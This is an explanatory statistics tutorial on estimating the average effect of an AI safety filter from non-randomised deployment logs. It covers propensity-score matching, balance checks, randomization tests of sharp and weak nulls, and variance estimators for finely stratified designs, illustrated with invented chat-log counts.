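# Estimating the average effect of an AI safety intervention from matched deployment logs

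## Judging a safety filter from logs that nobody randomised

A safety intervention is any measure meant to reduce the harm an AI system does in use, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers or a new model version that refuses more requests. Its average effect is the harm that occurs with the intervention minus the harm that would occur without it, averaged over some set of conversations. An operator who assigns the intervention at random can estimate this effect by comparing the conversations that received it with those that didn't. Often the operator has only a deployment log, which records real conversations, the intervention each one received and what followed, and the intervention was not assigned at random. In that case the analyst can use matching, a statistical method that groups conversations that looked similar before the intervention and compares the outcomes of those that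 received it with the outcomes of those that didn't.

Take a chat service that runs a safety filter on some of its conversations. The filter reads each answer the model drafts and blocks it if it looks dangerous, much as the monitors in OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* block responses that look unsafe. The outcome is whether a harmful answer gets through to the user. Filtering costs money and annoys people, so the service uses it mostly where trouble seems likely. Suppose that one month's log holds 10,000 conversations, with these invented counts:

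| Opening prompt | Filter on | Harmful answers | Rate | Filter off | Harmful answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1,600 | 128 | 8% | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Low risk | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 7,600 | 76 | 1% |
| All | 2,000 | 130 | 6.5% | 8,000 | 156 | 1.95% |

Among high-risk prompts, the rate of harmful answers is 8% with the filter and 20% without it, and among low-risk prompts the filtered rate is half the unfiltered one. But in the bottom row, which combines the two groups, the rate is 6.5% with the filter and just under 2% without it, so the filter appears to more than triple the rate of harm. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It arises here because 80% of the filtered conversations opened with a high-risk prompt, against 5% of the unfiltered ones. Risk is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the treatment (here, the filter) and the outcome.

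The same problem arises in other parts of an AI service. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a router, the component that decides which model answers a query. If the router sends the hard queries to the larger model, that model may look worse in the log. GPT-5 uses a router of this sort, which picks a model partly by the complexity of the conversation (OpenAI, *GPT-5 System Card*, 2025).

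### The outcome that the log leaves out

Statisticians reason about such cases with potential outcomes. For each conversation, let Y(1) be what would happen with the filter on and Y(0) what would happen with it off, each coded 1 if a harmful answer gets through and 0 if not. The effect of the filter on that conversation is Y(1) − Y(0). It equals −1 where the filter stops an answer that would otherwise have reached the user, and 0 where the filter makes no difference. It could even be +1, say if a block provokes the user into a rewording that works. With Z = 1 for a filtered conversation and Z = 0 for an unfiltered one, the outcome in the log is

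Y = Z·Y(1) + (1 − Z)·Y(0).

One of the two potential outcomes is therefore always missing. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010) treats causal inference as a missing-data problem in which the analyst must predict each unit's unobserved outcome.

The difficulty mostly disappears on a benchmark, because a tester can run the same prompt with and without the filter. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes such a test. A language model answered 527 of 720 prompts labelled harmful with no filter, and 17 with a filter called Jev in front of it. But benchmark prompts are not the prompts a service's users send. Evaluations before deployment do not always predict behaviour in the real world, according to CADE's summary of the international assessment, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

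An operator can sometimes settle the question by randomising in live use. For refusals, Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, notes that ethical and operational constraints limit such experiments at the frontier laboratories, and that platforms that reach a model through a fixed interface cannot run them at all. Those platforms have to rely on logs.

### What the comparison has to assume

A covariate is a feature of the unit that was fixed before the treatment, such as the opening prompt, a classifier's risk score for that prompt, the user's history or the date. The propensity score is the probability that a unit with covariates x receives the treatment, e(x) = P(Z = 1 | x). In the table it is 1,600/2,000 = 0.8 for high-risk prompts and 400/8,000 = 0.05 for low-risk ones. Outside experiments the true score is unknown, so analysts estimate it, most often with a logistic regression of the treatment on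 the covariates.

Matching recovers a causal effect only if the recorded covariates account for everything that affected both the use of the filter and the outcome. Formally, (Y(1), Y(0)) must be independent of Z given x. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomization-Based Inference for Average Treatment Effects in Inexactly Matched Observational Studies*, call this the assumption of no unobserved covariates. It fails in the running example if, say, an engineer switches the filter on by hand for accounts that a colleague has complained about, and the complaint is not logged. Stuart notes that matching on a recorded covariate reduces this problem somewhat, because it also partly matches on any unrecorded covariate that correlates with it. But the assumption cannot be tested directly from the data.

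Overlap, or positivity, is the condition that every unit could have been in either group. Zhu and colleagues state it as a propensity score between δ and 1 − δ, for some fixed δ > 0. The invented service satisfies this condition, though only narrowly at the low end. If the service had filtered every high-risk conversation, the log would contain no unfiltered high-risk conversations, and more data would not help. A milder problem can arise even where the rules permit both options, because a month's log may happen to contain no unfiltered conversations of some rare type.

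The comparison also assumes that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome. Chat logs may violate this assumption. A user whose request the filter blocks may try again in a second conversation, so the first conversation's treatment affects the second's outcome. At OpenAI, a blocked biology answer also triggers a review, and misuse can get the account suspended, which prevents later conversations. Making the user the unit of analysis, rather than the conversation, removes some of this interference, but some remains if users share ways to get past the filter.

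A related requirement is that "filter on" should mean the same thing throughout the logs. *Planning the Analysis*, a primer from Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, gives the example of a drug whose dose varies while the data record only whether the patient took it. The same problem arises when a filter's blocking threshold changes halfway through the month but the logs record only whether the filter was on.

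### Building the matched sets

Stuart divides matching into four stages: defining closeness, forming the matched sets, checking their quality, and analysing outcomes. Because analysts don't look at the outcomes until the last stage, they can try many matched samples without being suspected of choosing the one that gave the answer they wanted.

The first step is to choose the covariates. Stuart advises including them generously, because omitting a confounder can cause a large bias, while including an unnecessary covariate only slightly reduces precision. The firm exception is any variable that the treatment may have changed. For example, conversation length is a poor covariate if users give up early or start arguing when the filter blocks them. The opening prompt is safe to match on because the user wrote it before the filter acted.

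The next job is to turn the covariates into a distance between any two units. Requiring identical values is the ideal, and it breaks down quickly. Stuart recounts a 1947 study with 671 treated and 523 untreated people, in which only 23 pairs agreed exactly on six categorical covariates. A common alternative is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = (x₁ − x₂)′ Σ⁻¹ (x₁ − x₂),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the covariates, so that each difference counts relative to how much that covariate normally varies. It works well with fewer than about eight covariates. It also has quirks. Rosenbaum (2020), in *Modern Algorithms for Matching in Observational Studies*, observes that with American data it puts far more weight on pairing residents of Wyoming than on pairing men with men, because rare traits have small variances. A rare language tag in a chat log would have the same effect. Rosenbaum's remedy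 is to replace the values by ranks and rescale them.

Analysts can instead match on the propensity score, which compresses all the covariates into one number. Among units with the same score, the covariates have the same distribution in the treated and untreated groups. Matching on the score therefore balances the groups as a whole, but two conversations with equal scores may still be quite different, so analysts often combine the two measures by minimising the Mahalanobis distance only among units with similar propensity scores.

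A caliper limits how far apart those scores may be. A common choice is 0.2 standard deviations of the logit of the propensity score, log(e/(1 − e)). Stuart reports that a caliper of this width removes 98% of the bias from a normally distributed covariate if the logits vary twice as much among the treated as among the untreated. Matching can also penalise pairs that exceed the caliper instead of forbidding them. *Pre-analysis protocol for an observational study on the effects of adolescent sports* (2022) specifies a penalty of 1,000 on the distance for such pairs.

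The analyst then uses the distances to form matched sets. In pair matching, each treated unit gets the nearest available untreated one. A greedy algorithm takes the best remaining partner for each treated unit in turn, which can leave the last units with very poor matches. An optimal algorithm minimises the total distance over all pairs. Where untreated units are plentiful, each treated unit can have several, but Rosenbaum shows that the benefit of adding more shrinks quickly. In a simple model with κ untreated units per treated one, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1 + 1/κ, which is 2 for pairs, 1.25 when κ is four and 1.1 when κ is ten. The added partners are also worse matches, because they are farther from the treated unit than the first.

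The invented log has too few unfiltered high-risk conversations for pairing, with only 400 to match against 1,600 filtered ones. If the analyst uses each conversation once, 1,200 filtered conversations drop out, all of them from the high-risk group the operator cares about most. Reusing unfiltered conversations would keep them all in, but Rosenbaum considers this inefficient because using a control twice doesn't add a second independent observation.

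Full matching avoids the loss by sorting all the units into separate sets, each with either one treated unit and one or more untreated units, or one untreated unit and several treated units. *One-shot variable-ratio matching with fine balance* (2025) gives essentially this definition. The high-risk conversations then form 400 sets of one unfiltered and four filtered, and the low-risk conversations form 400 sets of one filtered and 19 unfiltered, so all 10,000 are kept. Stuart cites a study of coaching for the SAT, an American college admissions test, in which the coached and uncoached students began 1.1 standard deviations apart on the propensity score. Full matching reduced the gap to between 0.01 and 0.02.

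### Checking the balance

The standard check is the standardized mean difference, which analysts compute for each covariate:

d = (mean among treated − mean among untreated) / √((s₁² + s₀²)/2).

Here s₁² and s₀² are the covariate's variances in the treated and untreated groups. Stuart divides by the treated group's standard deviation instead, and recommends using the same divisor before and after matching so that a change in d reflects a change in the means. The high-risk flag in the running example has means of 0.80 and 0.05, so the formula above gives d = 2.33 before matching. The full match reduces d to zero once the analyst weights the sets properly.

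Researchers commonly accept a match when |d| is below 0.1 or 0.2 for every covariate. *Propensity-score matching analysis in COVID-19-related studies* (2024) gives 0.1 as the usual threshold, while Zhu and colleagues cite 0.2. The sports protocol uses both. Under it, researchers try full matches with different limits on set size, keep the one with the fewest covariates between 0.1 and 0.2, and declare failure if every version leaves some covariate at 0.2 or above.

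The standardized difference is a better check of whether the groups differ than a significance test. The test result depends on both the size of the difference and the size of the sample, whereas the standardized difference does not depend on sample size, as *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* points out. Stuart mentions an example in which discarding untreated units at random seemed to improve balance, only because the test lost power. With a log of several million conversations, the test would have the opposite problem and flag trivial differences as significant.

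Rosenbaum gives a worked example of good matching. He compared the bone density of 49 adolescents taking a common class of antidepressants with that of ten matched controls for each, drawn from a pool of 6,435. Girls made up 67.3% of the treated group, 67.3% of the matched controls and 46.3% of the controls he left out. Hispanic adolescents made up 14.3%, 14.9% and 39.9% of the same three groups.

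The limits are conventions, and they are looser than they look. If a risk score runs from 0 to 1 and has a pooled standard deviation of 0.25, then |d| < 0.1 allows an average gap of just under 0.025 between filtered and unfiltered conversations, and |d| < 0.2 allows twice that. A small average gap also doesn't mean that the conversations in each pair are similar in risk. If the filtered conversation were riskier in half the pairs and the unfiltered one in the other half, the gaps could cancel and leave d near zero.

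### Which average the operator wants

The filter's effect differs between high-risk and low-risk conversations, so "the average effect" is incomplete until someone says which conversations to average over. Greifer and Stuart (2021), in *Choosing the Causal Estimand for Propensity Score Analysis of Observational Studies*, make the target population part of the definition of an effect. Two choices matter here. The sample average treatment effect covers all N units in the matched data:

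λ = (1/N) Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)].

The effect on the treated, or ATT, takes the same mean over only the units that received the intervention.

Suppose risk level is the only confounder and the rates in the table are the true ones. The filter then lowers the rate of harmful answers by 12 percentage points for high-risk conversations and by half a point for low-risk ones. A fifth of all 10,000 conversations are high-risk, so the average effect across them is 0.2 × (−12) + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −2.8 points. Among the 2,000 filtered conversations, four fifths are high-risk, so the average effect is −9.7 points.

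An operator choosing between filtering everything and having no filter needs the −2.8 estimate, which means 280 fewer harmful answers a month with the filter. An operator who wants to know what removing the current filter would do needs the −9.7 estimate, which means 194 more harmful answers without it, all in the conversations it now covers. The IQSS primer makes the same distinction, between universal policies and withholding a treatment from those who would otherwise get it.

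The two figures are linked by an identity from *Introducing the CP-plot for Causal Inference with Observational Studies* (2026): the overall average effect equals the share treated times the effect on the treated, plus the share untreated times the effect on the untreated. In the example, the effect on the untreated is −1.075 points, so the overall average is 0.2 × (−9.7) + 0.8 × (−1.075) = −2.8 points. Extending the filter to the remaining 8,000 conversations would therefore stop only 86 more harmful answers, rather than the 776 a manager would expect if they took −9.7 as the benefit of expansion.

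The choice of matching method can determine which average effect is estimated without anyone noticing. Matching each treated unit to its nearest neighbours nearly always estimates the effect on the treated units, whereas full matching can estimate either that or the effect on the full population, depending on the weights. If the analyst drops treated units that have no match, the estimate applies to neither population. In the invented log, the 800 available pairs are half high-risk and half low-risk, and their average effect is −6.25 points, which is not an average the operator asked for.

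Defining the average effect over the conversations in the log, rather than over a larger population, suits an operator well. *Propensity Score Propagation* (Heng, Shen and Guo, 2026) recommends this approach for data that cover a fixed or nearly complete set, such as all the counties of the United States, and a service's log for one month is such a set. The only randomness is then in which conversations got the filter.

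If the two conversations in a matched pair had identical covariates and nothing relevant went unrecorded, each would have been equally likely to be the filtered one. The analyst could then use the methods of randomised experiments to test both the hypothesis that the filter changed nothing for anyone and the weaker hypothesis that its effects average out to zero. But real pairs are not identical, because a classifier returns a score and a prompt at 0.83 may be matched with one at 0.79. Heng and colleagues cite recent work in which such leftover differences invalidate the inference even in very large samples. Zhu and colleagues propose correcting for them by reweighting each unit by its estimated chance of having been the treated one in its matched set.

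The method comes from biostatistics, where a unit is usually a person and the covariates are a short list of measurements. In a chat log, the most important covariate is text, the same user may appear forty times, and software often decides who gets the filter. It is unclear whether a correction built for biostatistical data can be trusted on chat logs.

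## No effect on anyone, or no effect on average

If two matched conversations have identical covariates and nothing relevant went unrecorded, they have the same propensity score, e. The chance that only the first was filtered is e(1 − e), the same as the chance that only the second was, so each was equally likely to be the filtered one. Likewise, in a set of n conversations with one filtered member, each had a 1/n chance of being that member. The analyst can therefore treat the log as many small randomized experiments with known assignment probabilities.

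In randomization inference, those lotteries are the only source of chance. The analyst holds both potential outcomes of every conversation fixed and works out how the comparison would have varied if the lotteries had gone differently. R. A. Fisher introduced the idea in 1935 with an experiment on tea, which *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2025) retells. A colleague claimed to be able to tell whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so someone who was only guessing would sort them all correctly with probability 1/70, or about 1.4%. Rosenbaum extended this reasoning to matched studies in which nobody had randomized the treatment.

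### Reshuffling the labels

In the six invented pairs below, a reviewer has scored each conversation for harm from 0 to 10.

| Pair | Filtered | Unfiltered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | −5 |

The average difference is −2.67. Fisher's null hypothesis is that the filter did not change any conversation's outcome, so Yᵢ(1) = Yᵢ(0) for every i. Statisticians call this hypothesis sharp because it specifies every missing outcome. The filtered conversation in pair 1 scored 2, so under the hypothesis it would also have scored 2 without the filter, and its partner would have scored 5 either way. If the lottery had assigned the filter to the partner instead, the difference in that pair would have been +3.

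Swapping the labels in a pair thus flips the sign of its difference, and six pairs allow 2⁶ = 64 assignments. The analyst computes the average difference under each one. The p-value is the share of assignments whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. All six observed differences are negative, so only the real assignment and the one with every label swapped give an average at least 2.67 from zero, and the p-value is 2/64, or 0.031.

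If the sharp null is true, the real assignment is one random draw from the list of 64, so the chance that it falls among the most extreme 5% is at most 5%. Ritzwoller and colleagues give the general theorem, which goes back to Hoeffding in 1952 and covers any test statistic and any sample size. This guarantee is valuable when outcomes are skewed, as harm usually is. *Beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and Miratrix, 2018) gives an example in which a t test on samples of 1,000 and 30 from a skewed distribution wrongly rejects equal means more than 10% of the time, despite a nominal error rate of 1%. The reshuffling test keeps its stated error rate in that setting.

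Larger sets work the same way, except that the filtered label can move to any member of the set. The full match from the previous section had 400 sets of five and 400 sets of twenty, which allow 5⁴⁰⁰ × 20⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁸⁰⁰ assignments. That is too many to list, so the analyst draws some at random. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the analyst counts the real assignment as one of the draws. With 999 random draws and the real one, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000.

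### From the test to an interval

The same procedure can test whether the filter changed every score by some constant c. The analyst subtracts c from each filtered conversation's score and tests whether any effect remains. The values of c that the test does not reject at the 5% level form a 95% confidence interval for the constant effect.

With only six pairs, the interval runs from the smallest difference, −5, to the largest, −1. If c is −0.5, all six adjusted differences are still negative and the p-value is again 0.031, so the interval excludes −0.5. If c is −2, some of the adjusted differences are positive and the test does not reject.

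This interval makes sense only if the effect is the same for everyone. That is doubtful for harm scores and nearly impossible for the 0/1 outcome in the running example, where a constant effect could only be −1, 0 or +1. A filter that lowers the rate of harm by 2.8 percentage points changes the outcome of some conversations but not others.

### When gains and losses cancel

Jerzy Neyman's hypothesis, the weak null, is only that the mean of Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) is zero. Individual effects can be positive or negative, as long as they average to zero.

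In a modified version of the running example, the filter's effects cancel out. Among the 2,000 high-risk conversations, the filter still cuts the rate of harmful answers from 20% to 8%. Among the 8,000 low-risk ones, the rate now rises from 1% to 4%, because clumsy blocks lead some users to reword their requests and get harmful answers. Filtering everything would prevent 240 harmful answers in the first group and cause 240 in the second. The average effect is zero, so the weak null is true, but the sharp null is false because filtering changes the outcome of 480 conversations.

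The weak null does not determine the missing outcomes. A filtered low-risk conversation that ended in harm may be one of the 240, or it may have ended that way regardless. Many completed logs are consistent with the weak null, and each implies a different distribution for the test statistic. The analyst can still reshuffle as if the sharp null held, but in large samples the resulting test is valid for the weak null only if the reshuffled differences vary at least as much as the real difference would over repeated lotteries.

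They can spread far less widely. Take an unmatched experiment on 1,000 conversations that gives the filter to 100 of them at random. The outcome is a harm score whose variance is 4 with the filter and 1 without it, and the average effect is zero. Neyman's formula for the variance of the difference in means is

Var = S₁²/N₁ + S₀²/N₀ − S_τ²/N,

where S₁² and S₀² are the variances of the two potential outcomes over all N conversations, N₁ and N₀ are the group sizes, and S_τ² is the variance of the individual effects. If the conversations that score high with the filter are also those that score high without it, S_τ² can be as low as (2 − 1)² = 1. The variance is then 0.0400 + 0.0011 − 0.0010, or about 0.040.

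*A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (Ding, 2014) gives the corresponding variance under reshuffling as N·s²/(N₁N₀), where s² is the variance of the pooled observed outcomes. Here s² is about (100 × 4 + 900 × 1)/1,000 = 1.3, so the reshuffling variance is about 0.014. This is too small because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 noisy filtered scores, and reshuffling moves about 90 of them into the large group, where each score has less weight in the mean.

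A nominal 5% test rejects when the difference exceeds 1.96 × √0.0144, or about 0.24. The true standard deviation of the difference is about 0.20, so the test rejects a true weak null about 24% of the time. With the group sizes swapped, so that the larger group has the noisier outcomes, the same test rejects less than 0.1% of the time.

Ding's general formula shows when the problem disappears. In large samples, the reshuffling variance exceeds Neyman's estimate of the variance, which leaves out the S_τ² term, by about

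(1/N₀ − 1/N₁)(S₁² − S₀²) + τ²/N,

where τ is the average effect. Under the weak null the second term is zero, and the first is zero if the groups are equally large or the outcomes equally variable. A 0/1 outcome with mean p has variance p(1 − p), so equal means imply equal variances. In an unmatched experiment, an operator who only counts harmful answers is therefore safe.

### Dividing by a suitable standard error

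For other outcomes, the remedy is studentization, which means dividing the estimate by a standard error that lets the two groups have different variances:

t = (difference in means) / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₀²/N₀).

Here s₁² and s₀² are the observed variances within the two groups. The analyst recomputes the whole ratio, denominator included, at every reshuffle.

The quantity under the root is Neyman's variance estimator. It omits the S_τ² term because one potential outcome is always missing, so nobody can estimate how much the individual effects vary. Including that term could only lower the variance, so the estimator is on average too large or exactly right. In the example, it averages 0.0411, while the true variance is 0.0401.

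Wu and Ding (2018), in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments*, proved that reshuffling t works for both hypotheses. The test is exact for the sharp null at any sample size. In large samples, it rejects a true weak null no more often than its nominal rate, because the reshuffled values of t approach a standard normal distribution and the actual distribution of t is no wider. In the example, the rejection rate falls from 24% to a little under 5%. In their simulations of experiments with three or four arms, five units per arm was plainly too few for the large-sample theory to hold, but results with 20 were close to it.

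Wu and Ding's proof also covers stratified experiments, but only those with a fixed number of large strata. Matching produces many small sets. Wu and Ding conjecture that similar results hold for these, and leave the details to later work.

### Why pairs are safer than lopsided sets

With pairs, even the plain difference in means does no damage. Let Dᵢ be the observed difference in pair i, τᵢ the average effect on its two members, and n the number of pairs. Reshuffling flips the signs of the Dᵢ, so the variance of their reshuffled average is ΣDᵢ²/n². The expected value of Dᵢ² is Var(Dᵢ) + τᵢ², and adding up over pairs gives

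E[ΣDᵢ²/n²] = Var(D̄) + Στᵢ²/n².

The left side is the average reshuffling variance, and the first term on the right is the true variance of the estimate. The remaining term cannot be negative, so the reshuffling test on pairs tends to be conservative, whatever the individual effects are. Heß and Schmidt (2026), in *Don't Drop the Singletons*, summarise a sharper 2022 result by Bai, Romano and Shaikh, who showed that a suitably adjusted standard error brings the error rate for the weak null to exactly the nominal level in large samples of pairs.

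The argument depends on each pair having one filtered and one unfiltered conversation. Suppose we instead sort the 1,000 conversations from the earlier example into 100 sets, each with one filtered and nine unfiltered. If the average effect is zero and the variance within every set is 4 for filtered conversations and 1 for unfiltered ones, then, as before, the true variance is about 0.040, the reshuffling variance is about 0.014, and the test rejects 24% of the time.

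Lopsided sets also remove the protection that 0/1 outcomes provided. In the example where gains and losses cancel, the overall rate of harm is 4.8% both with and without the filter, so the overall variances are equal. But the lotteries take place within the sets, where the rates differ. The rate is 8% with the filter and 20% without it in the high-risk sets, and 4% with it and 1% without it in the low-risk sets. The 400 low-risk sets hold 80% of all the conversations but have only one filtered conversation each, so those filtered conversations account for about four fifths of the variance of the estimate.

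Suppose the filter only prevents harm in the first group and only causes it in the second. If we weight each set's difference by the set's size, the true standard error of the estimated average effect is 0.87 percentage points, but reshuffling gives an estimate of 0.56. So a nominal 5% test of the weak null rejects about 21% of the time on the kind of matched data that full matching produces from the running example.

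### A standard error for sets with a lone member

Studentizing requires a standard error. Neyman's can't be used here because it requires the variance of the filtered outcomes within each set, which is undefined when a set has only one filtered conversation. In a full match, every set has exactly one treated or exactly one untreated unit. Fogarty (2017) calls such designs finely stratified in *On mitigating the analytical limitations of finely stratified experiments*.

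With sets of equal size, the usual solution is to treat each set's difference τ̂ᵢ as one observation. If there are B sets and their mean difference is Δ̂, the estimated variance is

S² = Σ(τ̂ᵢ − Δ̂)² / (B(B − 1)).

For pairs, this is the variance estimate used in the paired t test. On average it exceeds the true variance by Σ(τ̄ᵢ − Δ̄)²/(B(B − 1)), where τ̄ᵢ is the true average effect in set i and Δ̄ is the true overall average. The excess arises because sets differ partly through the lotteries and partly because the filter has a larger effect in some sets than in others. The estimate includes both kinds of variation, but the second would remain however the lotteries went.

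Fogarty uses the covariates to take out part of this second source. The analyst multiplies each set's difference by wᵢ = Bnᵢ/N, where nᵢ is the size of the set, and regresses the result on a constant, the set's weight and the average covariates of its members. What the regression predicts no longer counts as noise. In matrix form, the estimator is

S² = (1/B²) · y′W(I − H)Wy, with yᵢ = τ̂ᵢ/√(1 − hᵢᵢ).

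W is the diagonal matrix of the weights, H is the matrix that turns the outcomes of a regression into its fitted values, and hᵢᵢ is H's i-th diagonal entry.

The estimator is not too small on average, even if the regression is badly wrong about how the effect depends on risk. The estimator's expected value splits into a part due to the lotteries and a part due to the true set effects. In the first part, the factor 1 − hᵢᵢ cancels and leaves exactly the true variance. The second part is the same quadratic form with the true effects in place of the estimates, and it is never negative because it is built on I − H. In large samples, adding the covariates never makes the estimator worse. Fogarty also gives a close variant, which standard software reports as the HC3 robust standard error of the regression's constant.

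In the example with cancelling effects, Fogarty's estimator gives a standard error of about 0.90 points, close to the true value of 0.87. A test that divides the estimated average effect by this standard error and compares the result with the normal distribution rejects about 4% of the time, while plain reshuffling rejected 21% of the time.

According to Fogarty, the version with covariates is safe for the average effect in the log itself, but it can be too small for the average effect in the larger population the log's conversations came from. This makes it unsuitable for claims about what the filter will do next month.

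Some overestimation of the variance is unavoidable. Bai, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *A New Design-Based Variance Estimator for Finely Stratified Experiments*, prove that, under mild conditions, the usual 95% interval reaches its stated coverage in large samples if and only if the variance estimator is not too small on average in the limit. They reduce the excess by putting similar sets next to each other and comparing neighbours. Their estimator beats Fogarty's in the limit unless the effect is a linear function of the covariates, and *Graph-Laplacian Variance Estimators for Finely Stratified Experiments* (2026) identifies the same exception. Bai and colleagues assume that all sets are the same size, but a full match of a chat log has sets of many sizes.

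None of these standard errors repairs unequal odds inside a set, which is what a pair scored 0.83 and 0.79 for risk may have.

### Ding's paradox

Under the sharp null, the filter changed no outcome, so its average effect is zero. Evidence against a zero average should therefore also be evidence against the sharp null. Ding showed that the standard tests often reject a zero average without rejecting the sharp null. He fixed the potential outcomes of 100 units, with an average effect of about 0.1, and randomly assigned treatment 1,000 times.

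With 50 units in each group, Neyman's test rejected the weak null 512 times, including all 497 times that the reshuffling test rejected the sharp null. With 70 treated units, 30 untreated units and more variable outcomes under treatment, Neyman's test rejected 70 times and the reshuffling test 8 times. The reshuffling test therefore rejected the sharp null less than 1% of the time, even though that null was false.

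The τ²/N term in the variance formula explains the balanced case. When there is a real average effect, pooling the two groups counts the gap between their means as noise. Neyman's estimator leaves the gap out because it measures each group's variation around its own mean. For the six pairs at the start of this section, for example, the estimated variance of the average difference is 1.56 under reshuffling and 0.44 by the paired formula.

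For rare outcomes in a long log, the paradox makes little practical difference. In the original running example, the filter helps both groups and 800 pairs are available. At the rates in the log, about 78 pairs would have harm only in the unfiltered conversation and 28 only in the filtered one. Ding's formulas for paired 0/1 outcomes then give test statistics of 4.86 for the sharp null and 4.93 for the weak null, which would lead to the same decision.

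The two test results also do not logically contradict each other, because failing to reject a hypothesis does not show that it is true, and the tests differ in their power to detect an effect. A valid test of the weak null is also a valid test of the sharp null, since the sharp null implies the weak one. An operator whose Neyman-style test rejects can therefore conclude that the filter changed something, even if the reshuffling test on the raw difference does not reject. *Statistical Science* published Ding's paper with discussion, including a comment by Loh and colleagues and Ding's *Rejoinder* (2018). Ding notes that studentizing does not remove the paradox, because the paradox also occurs in balanced experiments, and because with 0/1 outcomes every test statistic is equivalent to the difference in means.

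### Hypotheses in between

An operator may want to know whether the filter made any conversation worse. The sharp null is too narrow to answer this, and the average effect can be zero or beneficial even if some conversations got worse. Caughey and co-authors study a bounded null, which allows effects to vary as long as they all lie on one side of a limit, for example Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) ≤ 0 for every i.

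Caughey and colleagues found that the p-value from the ordinary one-sided reshuffling test of "no effect" is also valid for "no increase for anyone". If the filter raised no score and lowered some, a large positive difference is even less likely than if it had changed nothing. In their 16-unit illustration, the treated units average 1.13 more than the untreated ones. The one-sided p-value is 0.040 under the hypothesis that the treatment had no effect, 0.027 if it lowered two outcomes and left the rest unchanged, and 0.002 if it lowered all of them by 1.

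This also changes what the constant-effect interval means. A one-sided test that rejects "the effect is c for everyone" also rejects "the effect is at most c for everyone", so the interval's lower limit is a lower limit for the largest individual effect, even if effects vary. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) extends this to the second-largest effect, the third-largest and so on, with intervals that hold for all of them at once.

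Their example is the effect of benzene, a toxic solvent, on chromosome damage. They matched 20 unexposed people with 20 similar exposed ones and treated the 40 as a completely randomised experiment. The conventional analysis, which assumes the effect is the same for everyone, gave a 90% interval of 14.23 and above. That assumption is hard to believe in such uneven data, but the interval also holds for the largest individual effect without it. The further intervals imply, with 90% confidence, that benzene raises the damage in at least 15 of the 40 people, and by 5 or more in at least nine.

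This approach requires a statistic that rises whenever a treated outcome rises or an untreated one falls. The difference in means meets that condition. Student's t does not, because one very high treated score increases the standard error as well as the mean and can therefore lower t. Studentizing to protect the test of the average effect can then lose the guarantee for the bounded null.

The other condition is that the service grades harm on a finer scale than 0/1. A filter that helps on average may still harm a few users badly. Caughey and colleagues recommend rank-based statistics that give extra weight to extreme scores, which can detect such cases even when the average effect is beneficial. They can't do this with a 0/1 outcome, because every statistic then reduces to the difference in means.

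### Whether the sharp null is worth testing

Neyman dismissed the sharp null in 1935 as "uninteresting and academic". Later critics, including the statistician Andrew Gelman, object that an effect of exactly zero on everyone is not a serious possibility, so we learn little by rejecting it. Defenders such as Imbens and Rubin, in their 2015 textbook, answer that testing the sharp null is a useful first step, because if the data cannot rule out that the treatment had no effect on anyone, there may be little point in analysing how its effects vary.

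That defence is stronger for some interventions than for others. If a reviewer confirms that a filter blocked one dangerous draft that nothing else would have stopped, the filter changed at least one outcome, so the sharp null is false and no statistical test is needed. For a new model version or a reworded refusal, the log contains no such direct evidence, so it remains an open question whether the change had any effect. The test is also valuable when only a few dozen conversations got the intervention, because large-sample approximations are least reliable then.

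Whether to extend or remove the filter depends on how many harmful answers it prevents in total, so the operator needs to know its average effect. For pairs, the operator can use the reshuffling test for both hypotheses, but for a full match, the operator needs a standard error such as Fogarty's before making any claim about the average.

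## How leftover covariate differences bias the inference

The tests in the previous section treat each matched pair as if a fair coin had decided which conversation got the filter. If one conversation opened with a riskier prompt, and the service filters risky prompts more often, that conversation was more likely to be filtered and also more likely to end in harm. This biases the comparison against the filter and can make the filter look harmful even if it does nothing.

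According to Zhu and colleagues, analysts in most earlier matched studies ignored the covariate differences that remained after matching. They checked that every standardized difference was below a limit such as 0.2, or that the match passed a balance test, and then proceeded as if all units in a matched set had been equally likely to receive the treatment.

### The bias in one pair

Let A and B be the two conversations in a pair, and let p be the probability that A was the filtered one, given that exactly one of them was. The observed difference is Y_A(1) − Y_B(0) if A got the filter and Y_B(1) − Y_A(0) if B did, so its expected value is

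p[Y_A(1) − Y_B(0)] + (1 − p)[Y_B(1) − Y_A(0)].

The true average effect in the pair is

½[Y_A(1) − Y_A(0)] + ½[Y_B(1) − Y_B(0)].

Subtracting the true effect from the expected difference gives the bias:

(p − ½){[Y_A(1) + Y_A(0)] − [Y_B(1) + Y_B(0)]}.

Because the bias is a product, it is zero if the two matched conversations were equally likely to get the filter or if they would have had the same outcomes. A leftover difference in a covariate therefore causes bias only if the covariate is related both to which conversations get the filter and to harm. Riskier prompts are more likely to get the filter and more likely to lead to harm, so the bias is positive and makes the filter look less effective than it is.

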